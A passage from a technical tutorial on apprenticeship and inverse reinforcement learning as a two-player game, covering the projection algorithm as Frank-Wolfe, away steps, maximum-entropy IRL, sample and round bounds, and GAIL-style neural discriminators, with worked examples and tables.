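OGD's regret bound does not always depend on the number of constraints. Dann and colleagues show how to replace a long list of payoffs with a shorter vector when the payoffs all depend linearly on it. For example, if a thousand constraints are all linear functions of the same three measurements, the reward player can update a direction with three entries. The bound then depends on the norms of the measurement vector and the constraints' coefficient vectors.

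Recent work also offers a way to judge multiplier updates without using regret. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) proves that algorithms for approachability can be converted into algorithms for gradient equilibrium, and the reverse. Gradient equilibrium requires the average gradient over the rounds to go to zero. For OGD on upper limits, a related calculation is simple. As long as no step needs shortening, each multiplier rises by at least η times the latest violation, so

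average violation of limit i ≤ (λ_{N+1}(i) − λ₁(i))/(ηN).

In the robot example, the regret stays near 0.12 a round because η = 0.5 is too large for a long run. But neither multiplier exceeds 0.2, so the formula guarantees that after 100 rounds the mixture can exceed either limit by at most 0.004.

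## Follow-the-leader without a penalty: the projection algorithm

Multiplicative weights and online gradient descent both need a step size and a penalty that suits the set of rewards. The projection algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 needs neither. In every round, it sets the reward to the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the learner's mixture so far. This is a form of follow-the-leader (FTL), the rule that alternated between policies A and B in the small game and never found C.

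### The algorithm

Start with any policy π₀ and let μ̄₀ = μ(π₀). Round t then has three steps:

1. Set the reward weights to wₜ = μ_E − μ̄ₜ₋₁.
2. Find a policy πₜ that is optimal for wₜ.
3. Draw the line through μ̄ₜ₋₁ and μ(πₜ), and let μ̄ₜ be the point on it closest to μ_E.

The algorithm stops when the reward vector is no longer than ε. Step 3 is the projection in the algorithm's name. In symbols,

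μ̄ₜ = μ̄ₜ₋₁ + αₜ(μ(πₜ) − μ̄ₜ₋₁), where αₜ = (μ(πₜ) − μ̄ₜ₋₁)·(μ_E − μ̄ₜ₋₁) / ‖μ(πₜ) − μ̄ₜ₋₁‖².

If some mixture can match μ_E, then αₜ lies between 0 and 1, and μ̄ₜ is the feature expectation vector of a mixture that gives πₜ probability αₜ and multiplies every older probability by 1 − αₜ. When μ_E is estimated from a few demonstrations, there may be no mixture that matches the estimate, in which case αₜ has to be clipped to [0, 1].

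In the small game, μ_E = (0.5, 0.5) and the policies have feature expectations (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.6) for C. The algorithm starts from A, so the first reward is (−0.5, 0.5), and the learner replies with B. The point closest to μ_E on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is μ_E itself, so the algorithm stops after one round with an even mixture of A and B.

Starting from C is much slower. The first reward is (−0.1, −0.1), under which A and B tie. If the learner takes A, α₁ is only 0.038 and the mixture moves to (0.615, 0.577). The learner then replies with B, and the mixture moves to (0.573, 0.606). The learner keeps alternating between A and B, and after 100 rounds the mixture is still 0.034 from μ_E.

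### The same steps as Frank–Wolfe

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, show that the projection algorithm is an instance of Frank and Wolfe's 1956 method for minimising a smooth convex function h over a convex set. Each step computes the gradient of h at the current point, finds the point of the set that minimises the linear function with that gradient, and moves part of the way towards that point.

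Here the set contains the feature expectations of all mixtures, and the function is half the squared distance to the expert:

h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖².

The gradient of h at μ̄ₜ₋₁ is μ̄ₜ₋₁ − μ_E, which is −wₜ. Minimising the linear function is therefore the same as maximising wₜ·μ(π), an ordinary planning problem with reward wₜ. Step 3 is a line search, which picks the step length that lowers h the most.

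The set is a polytope that can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, so projecting μ_E onto it directly would be intractable for large problems. Frank–Wolfe avoids this by solving one planning problem per round. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, this makes the projection algorithm a projection-free method.

### Where the missing penalty comes from

To see the reward player's side, write the squared distance as a maximum:

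½‖μ_E − x‖² = max over w of [w·(μ_E − x) − ½‖w‖²].

The bracket is the imitation gap less a quadratic charge for long reward vectors, and w = μ_E − x maximises it. With gₜ = μ_E − μ(πₜ) and running total Sₜ as before, FTL picks the w that maximises the sum of the brackets over t rounds:

w·Sₜ − (t/2)‖w‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives wₜ₊₁ = Sₜ/t, which is μ_E minus the average of the learner's feature expectations. This is the negative gradient of h at the average policy. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues derive the same rule for other convex objectives, where the FTL cost is the objective's gradient at the average occupancy measure.

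*On Frank-Wolfe and Equilibrium Computation* (Abernethy and Wang, 2017) proves the equivalence for convex functions in general. With step length 1/t, Frank–Wolfe produces exactly the same sequence as FTL against a best-responding opponent. That step length weights all policies equally, but the projection algorithm's line search does not, so the algorithm does not match plain FTL exactly. Weighted versions of FTL cover other step lengths. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018), for example, obtains the popular step length 2/(t + 2) by giving round t a weight of t.

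The total above also has the form of follow-the-regularised-leader, with penalty ½‖w‖² and a step size of 1/t. The objective supplies one more unit of penalty in every round, so nobody has to add it. As a result, the reward settles down:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (gₜ − wₜ)/t.

The vector gₜ − wₜ is the difference between two feature-expectation vectors, so its length is at most the diameter D of the polytope. The reward therefore moves by at most D/t in round t, whereas FTL on the simplex could jump from one corner to another even after thousands of rounds. Each move adds at most D²/t to the regret, so the regret after N rounds is at most D²(1 + ln N). The best-responding learner has no regret, so h at the average is within D²(1 + ln N)/N of its minimum.

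This rate is for h, a squared distance, so it can't be compared directly with the 1/√N of the earlier rules. If the expert can be matched, the distance falls only as √(ln N/N), and the distance bounds the gap for rewards in the unit ball. Online gradient descent on the ball gives the same rate without the logarithm. Curvature removes the need to choose a step size for the reward player, but it does not reduce the number of rounds.

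It doesn't change the learner's replies either. Like the quadratic penalty in Shimkin's analysis, it changes only the length of the reward vector, and it adds a regret bound.

### Counting rounds

Syed and Schapire quote Abbeel and Ng's bound as

N = O( k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln( k/(ε(1 − γ)) ) )

for k features between 0 and 1. Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm by applying the standard Frank–Wolfe theorem, which bounds the excess of h after t rounds by 2D²/(t + 1), with D at most √k/(1 − γ).

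Abbeel and Ng's own proof also contains enough to remove it. If d is the current distance to μ_E, one round multiplies d² by at most

k / (k + (1 − γ)²d²).

(Their lemma has k² instead of k because it bounds the length of a feature-expectation vector by k/(1 − γ) rather than √k/(1 − γ), but the theorem uses k.) Progress is slowest when d is small. Their proof applies the slowest factor, the one for d = ε, to every round, which produces the logarithm. Taking reciprocals instead shows that 1/d² rises by at least (1 − γ)²/k per round, so k/(ε(1 − γ))² rounds are enough.

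With k = 100 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.05, the original argument gives a bound of about 424,000 rounds and the sharper one gives 40,000. Both are far above MWAL's bound, which grows with ln k, but the projection algorithm's guarantee is stronger because a small Euclidean distance limits the gap under every reward in the unit ball, including rewards with negative weights.

### Max-margin: choosing the mixture afresh

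Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, max-margin, stores all the policies found so far. In each round it finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every stored policy by the largest margin. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates one point from a group of others. Arbital describes the result as a classifier that can tell the expert from all of the learner's earlier strategies.

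The best weight vector points from the closest mixture of the stored policies to μ_E. Max-margin therefore does in effect what the projection algorithm does, but recomputes all the mixture's probabilities in every round. Zahavy and colleagues (2021) identify max-margin as "fully corrective" Frank–Wolfe. In the small game, max-margin starts from C and adds A, then B. An even mixture of A and B matches the expert, so max-margin drops C from the mixture and stops after two rounds.

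In Abbeel and Ng's experiments on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, averaged over 40 runs, the two algorithms converged at fairly similar rates, "with the projection version doing slightly better". The 2021 paper also states that max-margin converged faster in these experiments, which contradicts the original report. The runs may have been too short for max-margin to show an advantage. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, cite a lower bound of order 1/t on the error of any method that adds one corner per round, which holds as long as there are no more rounds than dimensions. Abbeel and Ng plotted only 30 rounds, fewer than their 64 features.

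### Away steps

In the small game, the projection algorithm is slow when it starts from C because it can only reduce C's probability by adding more of A and B. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi describe this zig-zagging as typical when the solution lies on the boundary of the polytope. Imitation problems often have such solutions, because an expert who is optimal for some non-constant reward is on the boundary.

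An away step removes probability from an old policy directly. In each round, the algorithm finds the best response as usual, and also the stored policy that does worst under the current reward. It then compares two directions, towards the best response and away from the worst stored policy, and takes whichever lowers h more steeply. Moving away from a policy lowers its probability and scales up the others. If the probability reaches zero, the algorithm deletes the policy; this is called a drop step.

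The table shows the distance to μ_E in the small game, starting from C.

| After round | Projection | With away steps | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 52 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1,244 | 0.010 | below 0.001 | 0 |

For the first 51 rounds the algorithm takes no away step, since most of the gain still comes from balancing A against B. In round 52 it moves away from C and cuts the distance by a factor of ten. A round with an away step still requires solving a planning problem, because the algorithm needs the best response to compare the two directions.

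With away steps, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round on average, which optimisers call linear convergence. Zahavy and colleagues' 2020 paper applies the theorem of Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi to imitation:

h(μ̄_N) ≤ h(μ̄₁)·exp(−ρN), where ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k).

The number of rounds then grows only as ln(1/ε). The theorem requires a smooth objective with curvature in every direction, such as the squared distance, and a polytope, which any finite decision process has. This form of the theorem also assumes that some mixture matches μ_E and that best responses are exact. The constant in ρ allows for drop steps, which may make little progress. Each drop removes a policy that an earlier step added, so at most half of the steps can be drops, as *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2013) explains.

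C is the facial distance of the polytope, the smallest distance between a face and any mixture of the corners not on it. In the small game it is 0.141, the distance from policy C to the edge between A and B. If the feature expectations filled a cube with sides of 1/(1 − γ), it would be 1/((1 − γ)√k), and ρ would be 1/(8k²). *Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes* (2022) gives bounds of the same order in the dimension for the cube and the ℓ₁-ball.

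The next table compares the guarantees for such a cube with 100 features.

| Target ε(1 − γ) | Abbeel and Ng's proof | Without the logarithm | Away steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 424,000 | 40,000 | 848,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 billion | 100 million | 1.5 million |

The away-step guarantee is better only for targets below about 0.0095. Real decision processes may be much worse than a cube. If two deterministic policies differ only in a state that the learner reaches once in a million episodes, their feature expectations are almost identical. If both are corners of the polytope, C is at most the distance between them, so the guaranteed rate is negligible. Zahavy and colleagues leave open the problem of bounding C in terms of the parameters of the decision process.

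### How this escapes the square-root limit

The 2020 paper states that methods based on no-regret play need at least order 1/ε² rounds. This is too strong as a claim about every game, since both MW and OGD approached the value of the small game at the rate 1/N. But a worst-case regret bound for linear payoffs cannot guarantee fewer rounds, because an unrestricted opponent can force regret of order √N.

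Away steps avoid this limit because their guarantee is not derived from the regret of a uniform average. In a uniform mixture, a policy played once in N rounds has probability 1/N, whatever is played later. If C appears once in the small game and every later reply is A or B, the mixture is at least 0.141/N from the expert, however well the reward player chooses. An error that falls as 1/N requires on the order of 1/ε rounds, far more than ln(1/ε). To converge faster, the algorithm has to adjust the probabilities of earlier policies in response to later ones.

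Weighting rounds unequally can also give fast rates within the no-regret framework. Wang and colleagues list a linearly convergent version of Frank–Wolfe that is still FTL against best response but weights each round according to the size of a loss term. The square-root limit therefore depends on how the rounds are averaged as well as on the game.

### The 2020 experiments

Zahavy and colleagues compared the projection algorithm with and without away steps on a 5-by-5 grid and in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. They ran each version ten times, for 100 rounds on the grid and 50 in the simulator. The version with away steps did clearly better in both, measured by the distance to the expert's feature expectations.

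The inner loop was approximate. On the grid, the learner ran 300 steps of Q-learning (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) for each reward and estimated its feature expectations from 300 trajectories. The advantage grew as the researchers gave the inner loop more computation, which fits a theorem that assumes exact replies. They did not compare either version with max-margin or MWAL, so the experiments suggest that away steps improve this algorithm, but not that they are the best choice overall.

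The paper also analyses a version of plain Frank–Wolfe that estimates the learner's feature expectations from samples. The number of trajectories sampled in round t grows as t², so the total over N rounds grows as N³. Reaching a distance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and therefore on the order of 1/ε⁶ trajectories.

### Close to the expert, for better or worse

If the final mixture is within ε of μ_E and the true weight vector w\* is no longer than 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

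|w\*·μ_E − w\*·μ̄| ≤ ‖w\*‖·‖μ_E − μ̄‖ ≤ ε.

The absolute value keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert as well as much worse, which Syed and Schapire count as a drawback. In the run that starts from C, C beats the expert on both features, but the algorithm spends its rounds replacing it with a mixture of A and B that is worse on both.

In their driving test, Abbeel and Ng aimed for close imitation. One of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in that demonstration and 0.133 for the learned policy. For the "nice" style, the figures were 0 and 0.0001. In the nasty style, the match was looser for the middle lane, where the demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time and the learner 32 per cent. Abbeel and Ng chose a single policy for each style by inspection, and the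 guarantee for the mixture does not cover a policy chosen this way.

The two-sided guarantee comes from allowing negative weights rather than from FTL, and it is safer when nobody knows which features are good. If the features have known signs, we can restrict w to non-negative values and keep the quadratic term. The FTL reward is then μ_E − μ̄ with every negative entry replaced by zero, as in ApproPO's projection for upper limits. Starting from C, this reward is immediately zero, so the algorithm stops with a policy that beats the expert. Because it stops once no shortfall remains, it does not search for the largest margin over the expert, unlike MWAL.

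## Gradient steps against an entropy-regularised learner

The projection algorithm returns a mixture of policies, and usually many mixtures match the expert's features equally well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature expectations and choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random. This gives a single stochastic policy, which a simple outer loop can find. The learner maximises the current reward plus an entropy bonus, and the reward player then moves the weights along μ_E − μ(π).

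### The soft response

The entropy H(π) of a policy is the expected sum over an episode of −ln π(a | s), which is large when the policy spreads its choices evenly. The learner maximises

w·μ(π) + βH(π),

where the temperature β > 0 sets the price of randomness. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact solution for β = 1. For general β, and features that may depend on the action as well as the state, it is

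Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ·E[V(next state)],

V(s) = β ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β),

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

The learner computes these backwards from the last step. This is ordinary value iteration, except that a soft maximum over actions replaces the hard one.

The soft maximum gives a state a higher value when it offers more options. Ziebart and colleagues draw a map with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first turn. A model that adds noise to each turn separately gives the path that branches off alone a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. Under the equations above with β = 1, the junction after the shared turn is worth ln 2 more than a single path, so the learner takes that turn with probability two thirds, and each path has a probability of one third.

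If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the soft response is no harder to compute than an ordinary one. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) cites results that soft policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's Q-values and deriving a new policy from them, converges linearly to the optimum for a fixed reward. But entropy does not remove the need to explore an unknown environment. The exponential lower bound of Swamy and colleagues applies to algorithms whose learner already has an entropy bonus.

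### A convex function whose slope is the mismatch

Define

L(w) = max over π of [w·μ(π) + βH(π)] − w·μ_E.

L is the score of the learner's best response, including its entropy bonus, minus the expert's score. The reward player minimises L, which is the same as maximising the expert's score minus the learner's.

For any single policy, the expression being maximised is a linear function of w with slope μ(π) − μ_E. L is the upper envelope of all these functions, so it is convex. To find its slope at w, let π_w be the response to w. At another reward w′ the learner could still play π_w, so

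L(w′) ≥ L(w) + (w′ − w)·(μ(π_w) − μ_E).

The vector μ(π_w) − μ_E is therefore a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches L at w and never rises above it. If the response is unique, only one such plane exists and its slope is the gradient. Gradient descent on L is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η(μ_E − μ(πₜ)),

which is the OGD update without the projection. It needs no derivative of the learner's policy, even though the policy changes with w. If the inner loop stops early, the step only approximates the gradient.

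At an unconstrained minimum the gradient is zero, so the learner matches the expert's features and gets the same reward as the expert under every linear reward function. The entropy bonus therefore does not lower the learner's reward below the expert's. Gleave and Toyer derive the same update by maximising entropy subject to matching the expert's features. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers in that problem, and each sets the penalty for a mismatch in its feature.

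### Two roads with and without entropy

In this version of the two-road game, the expert goes left 70 per cent of the time. The variable d is the weight on the left road minus the weight on the right.

Without entropy, L is 0.3d when d is positive and −0.7d when d is negative, with a kink at its minimum, d = 0. As in the original game, no reward makes the learner mix the roads in the right proportion unless it happens to break a tie that way.

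With entropy regularisation, the learner goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/β)). L is smooth, and its minimum is at d = β ln(7/3), or 0.847 when β = 1. At that reward the learner goes left 70 per cent of the time.

Both runs in the table start from equal weights, with η = 0.5 and β = 1. The learner without entropy breaks ties in favour of the left road.

| Round | d, no entropy | Chance of left | d, with entropy | Chance of left |
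|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0% | 0.20 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.46 | 61% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0% | 0.55 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.84 | 70% |

The run without entropy repeats every ten rounds, with seven lefts and three rights. Its mixture is perfect and its last policy never is.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, ran an outer loop of this kind with a plain planner. The planner gets a bonus for departing from the demonstrated path, so the expert's path has to score better than the alternatives by a margin, and the objective includes a quadratic penalty on the weights. They describe the objective as "convex, but nondifferentiable" and warn that its value often rises from one step to the next. For a constant step size, they prove convergence only to a region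 around the minimum. Steps that shrink as 1/t reach the minimum itself, but more slowly.

Entropy makes the learner's optimal policy change gradually with the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if two rewards are a distance δ apart, the optimal policy for one is suboptimal under the other by at most δ²/(2c), counting the entropy bonus. The constant c measures the curvature of the entropy term, and the result assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. In the two-road game, if d moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the old policy falls 0.1 below the best without entropy, but 0.005 below with entropy and β = 1. The learner can therefore start each inner loop from its last policy and should need little further optimisation.

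The final reward can therefore be used to produce a policy in the same environment, but it may fail in another one. In an example from the 2024 paper, the expert prefers one of two states, but its actions in the first environment do not affect where it goes. The opposite reward fits the demonstrations there equally well, and it nearly fits those in a second environment, where actions matter only slightly. In a third environment, the learner can choose to leave the state the expert prefers, and the learned reward makes it leave.

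### Choosing the temperature

A high temperature smooths L, while a low one brings back the kink and so requires smaller steps. In the two-road game with η = 0.5, the weights do not settle if β is below about 0.105, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did.

The effect of the temperature also depends on the set of allowed rewards. Doubling all the weights halves a soft learner's effective temperature, though it wouldn't change a plain planner's behaviour. The length of w therefore determines how strongly the soft learner favours the higher-reward action. Suppose the expert goes left 90 per cent of the time and the weights must lie on the simplex. Then d cannot exceed 1, and with β = 1 the learner goes left at most 73 per cent of the time. If the true reward counts only left trips, the learner trails the expert by 0.17, however long the outer loop runs.

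In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound this loss for any bounded reward class that contains the true reward. Their earlier bound covers only the estimation error. The entropy bonus adds at most β times the largest difference in entropy between two policies. With two actions and 30 steps per episode, that difference can reach 30 ln 2, or about 20.8. They suggest reducing β in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so that both errors fall at the same rate.

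### Which update did the original experiments use?

Ziebart and colleagues say only that gradient-based methods can find the optimum, but for their experiments they report using "online exponentiated gradient descent", an update of the multiplicative-weights type. Gleave and Toyer's pseudocode adds the gradient instead, and Swamy and colleagues use a follow-the-regularised-leader step in the algorithm they label with Ziebart's name. All three versions share the learner's soft response.

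With exact responses and suitable step sizes, all three rules approach the same minimum of L over a given set of rewards. If only one reward attains it, they converge to the same reward and policy. They can differ in speed and in what they return if stopped early. Ziebart and colleagues chose the multiplicative update partly because it acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favours rewards with few large weights. It also preserves the sign of each weight, which suits a road network where every mile and turn lowers a route's reward.

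The paper's task had 22 features, so OGD and MW would not have differed much in the number of rounds they needed. By the worst-case bounds for the simplex, OGD needs about 3.4 times as many rounds as MW here. The paper also mentions that the error in estimating the expert's features from a sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. This error is the same under either update.

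The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the features counted miles of each type of road and turns of each type. Given the start and end of a trip, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route. The figure was 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route. The strongest competitor, a model that adds noise to each turn separately, reached 77.7 per cent when it predicted the best route under its learned weights.

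This supports using the soft response for drivers who don't always take the best route. It does not isolate the effect of smoothness, because maximum margin planning also differs in its margin and its penalty. The researchers also limited the learner to a fixed set of reasonably good paths to save time. They did not compare exponentiated gradient steps with plain ones.

### When the environment is random

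A road network is deterministic, since a driver who chooses to turn left always does. For environments with random transitions, the 2008 paper weights each path by its probability under those transitions times the exponential of its reward. Gleave and Toyer show that this weighting can make the learner seek risk.

For example, suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble earns 2 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble's expected reward is −4, and with β = 1 the soft response takes it 1.8 per cent of the time. Under the 2008 approximation, the gamble's weight is ½e² + ½e⁻¹⁰, about 3.7, against 1 for the safe action, so the learner gambles 79 per cent of the time. The good outcome dominates because the approximation exponentiates rewards before averaging them. The argument about gradients also fails, because this learner no longer maximises reward plus entropy.

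Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by rewarding randomness only in the learner's actions. It leads to the soft response above, and L is convex whether or not the environment is random.

Another common objective is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's recorded actions under the soft policy. With unlimited demonstrations, or in a deterministic environment, it has the same minimum as L. In a random environment with limited data, it also depends on chance transitions in the recordings and can be non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give a two-step example with one random transition, where the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them. Unlike gradient steps on L, gradient steps on this objective therefore have no general guarantee of reaching the best reward.

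### How many demonstrations

The reward player does not know μ_E, so in practice it minimises a version of L that uses the average over m demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) ask how good the exact minimiser of this estimated loss is. They make two main assumptions:

- The reward is linear in k bounded features, and the weights lie in a Euclidean ball.
- L curves upwards in every direction at the best weights, so any change to the weights changes the learner's behaviour.

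The two-road game does not satisfy the second assumption if we use two weights, because adding the same amount to both has no effect. The assumption holds if we use d alone. In general, we can ignore directions that have no effect.

The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution over whole trajectories to the learner's, which is zero when the two are identical. Once m passes a threshold, the learner's divergence exceeds that of the best policy in the class by order 1/m. The threshold is high when the best policy is nearly deterministic, because rare actions provide little information about the weights. The expert need not be optimal for any reward in the class.

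In the two-road game, the share of left trips estimated from m recorded trips is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√m. KL divergence is roughly quadratic in that error. If the true share is 70 per cent, an estimate of 75 per cent gives a divergence of 0.0064, and an estimate of 72.5 per cent gives 0.0015. The expected divergence is therefore about 1/(2m), or 0.005 after 100 trips. With k weights, a deterministic environment and an expert who fits the model, it approaches k/(2m).

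The 1/m rate for the squared error in the weights is consistent with the slower 1/√m rate for the imitation gap, because the gap is proportional to the error itself. In the deterministic case with an expert who fits the model, no estimator can improve on order 1/m when L's curvature sets the scale. When transitions are random, the constant can be larger because that randomness also affects the recorded features.

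### How many rounds

The 1/m rate assumes that the outer loop has already found the minimum, so it does not bound how long the loop takes. To bound that time, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use their regret bound for the average reward, which covers learners with an entropy bonus. The bonus does not depend on w, so the reward player still faces linear scores, and projected OGD has regret of order √N over N rounds. With exact responses from the learner, the optimisation error (the amount by which the estimated loss at the average reward exceeds its minimum) therefore falls as 1/√N.

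Their 2024 paper uses this method with a reward for every state-action pair and a limit of 1 on the sum of the absolute rewards. OGD has a smaller regret bound than MW here, although such a limit might seem to favour MW. The Euclidean distance between two occupancy measures that each sum to one is at most √2, so OGD's regret is at most √(2N) when it starts from zero. With 1,000 state-action pairs, the bound for MW with two signed weights per pair is √(2N ln 2,000), so MW needs 7.6 times as many rounds to guarantee the same accuracy under these bounds.

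The regret bound does not take advantage of the smoothness of L. The 2026 paper gives a formula for the curvature, from which it follows that the curvature is at most B²/β in any direction. Here B bounds how far the learner's action choices can move its total feature vector from what it would expect. The textbook analysis of gradient descent with step size β/B² then gives

L(w_{N+1}) − L(w\*) ≤ B²‖w\* − w₁‖²/(2βN),

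where w\* now stands for the minimiser of L. This bound falls as 1/N and applies to the last reward, with no averaging. If w\* is an unconstrained minimum, the left side is exactly β times the KL divergence from the best policy's trajectories to those of the last policy, so that policy is good as well. In the two-road run, the error in d shrinks even faster near the minimum, by about a fifth in each round.

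OGD takes the same additive step in both analyses, so the faster rate comes from the learner, whose response is exact and changes smoothly. The difference matters when the optimisation error has to shrink as the number of demonstrations, m, grows. Reducing the error to the order of 1/m takes on the order of m² rounds under the regret bound and m rounds under the smooth bound. With 1,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, that means solving a million inner-loop problems rather than a thousand.

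## Neural-network discriminators in robotics and language models

The guarantees so far assume a reward that is linear in features chosen beforehand. Nobody knows which features to choose for a simulated humanoid learning to run or a language model learning to answer questions, so researchers use a neural-network discriminator as the reward.

### GAIL

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a discriminator D that takes a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the learner. The reward player raises

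E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_πE[ln(1 − D(s, a))],

where the first average is over the learner's behaviour and the second over the expert's. The learner earns −ln D(s, a), which is high wherever its behaviour looks like the expert's.

In each round, GAIL collects trajectories from the current policy and takes one discriminator step with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each weight. It then takes one policy step with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how much the policy can change. Since each gets only one step per round, GAIL does not compute a best response for either the discriminator or the policy.

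Ho and Ermon derive this objective from a general result in which the reward can be any table of numbers, one for each state and action, and the reward player incurs a convex penalty ψ that depends on the reward it chooses. The learner's final policy then minimises a distance, determined by ψ, between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus an entropy bonus. If ψ is zero for feature weights in the unit ball and infinite elsewhere, the distance is the one Abbeel and Ng used. Replacing the ball with the simplex gives Syed and Schapire's criterion. With no penalty, the learner must match the recordings exactly and avoid every action that happens to be missing from them. GAIL's penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero only when the two occupancy measures are identical.

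GAIL was tested on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the harder tasks. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tried, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6. On a reaching task, however, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

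Two other baselines used the linear reward classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, and both did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Both computed the best reward exactly in each round, whereas GAIL took a single gradient step. The comparison therefore supports using a richer reward class but does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

### Convex in functions but not in weights

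A discriminator with low regret would still give a good mixture policy, but the standard regret bounds do not apply to a network's weights. Ho and Ermon require their penalty to be convex over the whole table of rewards, but note that it may not be convex over a smaller set of parameters.

The difference appears in a network with one input, s, and two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, whose reward is f(s) = a·b·s. These reward functions form a convex set, because they are the functions c·s, where c = a·b can take any value between −1 and 1. If the expert's total of s exceeds the learner's by 1 in every round, the reward player scores c each round.

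- If online gradient descent (OGD) updates c directly, starting at 0 with a step size of 0.1, it reaches c = 1 after ten steps. Its total regret is 5.5, however long the game continues.
- If OGD updates the weights, the score is ab and its gradient is (b, a). At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, so the weights never move and regret grows by 1 a round. From a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the weights shrink towards the same point.

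A small random disturbance would let the weights in this example move again, but there is no general bound of this kind for larger networks. Averaging the weights is also different from averaging the rewards. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the reward f(s) = s, but their average, (0, 0), gives zero reward for every s. We therefore have to average the networks' outputs to form the average reward in the equilibrium guarantee.

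We can make the problem convex again by freezing all the layers except the last, so that the reward is linear in the features the frozen layers compute, or by running multiplicative weights over a fixed collection of networks. We can instead check the result afterwards by training a new discriminator to separate the expert's trajectories from all the learner's past trajectories. The gap under this discriminator, measured on new data, estimates a lower limit on the mixture's worst-case gap, because training may miss the reward with the largest gap.

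### Moment matching

Swamy and colleagues gave these methods a common framework in 2021. They call the expected total of a function along a trajectory a moment, so feature expectations are one kind of moment. They compare three kinds of game, each solved to within ε per step:

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Possible loss over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own trajectories | The environment | Order εT |
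| Action values in the expert's recorded states | Only the recordings | Order εT² |
| Action values in the states it visits itself | The environment and an expert to consult | Order εHT |

H measures how much harm one wrong action can do, which is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from it. GAIL is an instance of the game in the first row, and behavioural cloning belongs in the second. These bounds depend only on how accurately the players solve the game, so the choice of update rule affects them only through ε.

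Swamy and colleagues assume that the reward functions form a finite-dimensional, convex, compact set, and extend the results to kernel methods, where the reward is a weighted sum of similarities to recorded points. They also replace GAIL's logarithms with the imitation gap, which is linear in the reward function.

Their dual algorithm returns one policy, the entropy-regularised response to the average reward. This is convenient, but to guarantee a gap of δ per step, the proof needs an average regret of order δ³, because the temperature has to shrink along with δ. If the average regret falls as 1/√N over N rounds, halving δ therefore takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for the mixture policy.

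### Training on all past data or only the newest

Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) needs the total score of each candidate reward over all past rounds. With a neural network, we can approximate this total by storing the learner's trajectories from every round and training the discriminator on the whole pool. The pool behaves like the mixture of all past policies, so the reward that best separates it from the expert also has the highest total score. The reward player in Swamy and colleagues' 2023 pseudocode does this with a convex penalty term. The pseudocode adds the penalty, but a player who maximises should subtract it.

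The approximation requires three things:

- The pool must give every past round equal weight. A buffer that keeps only the latest round, with no penalty, recreates the player who jumped between the two roads.
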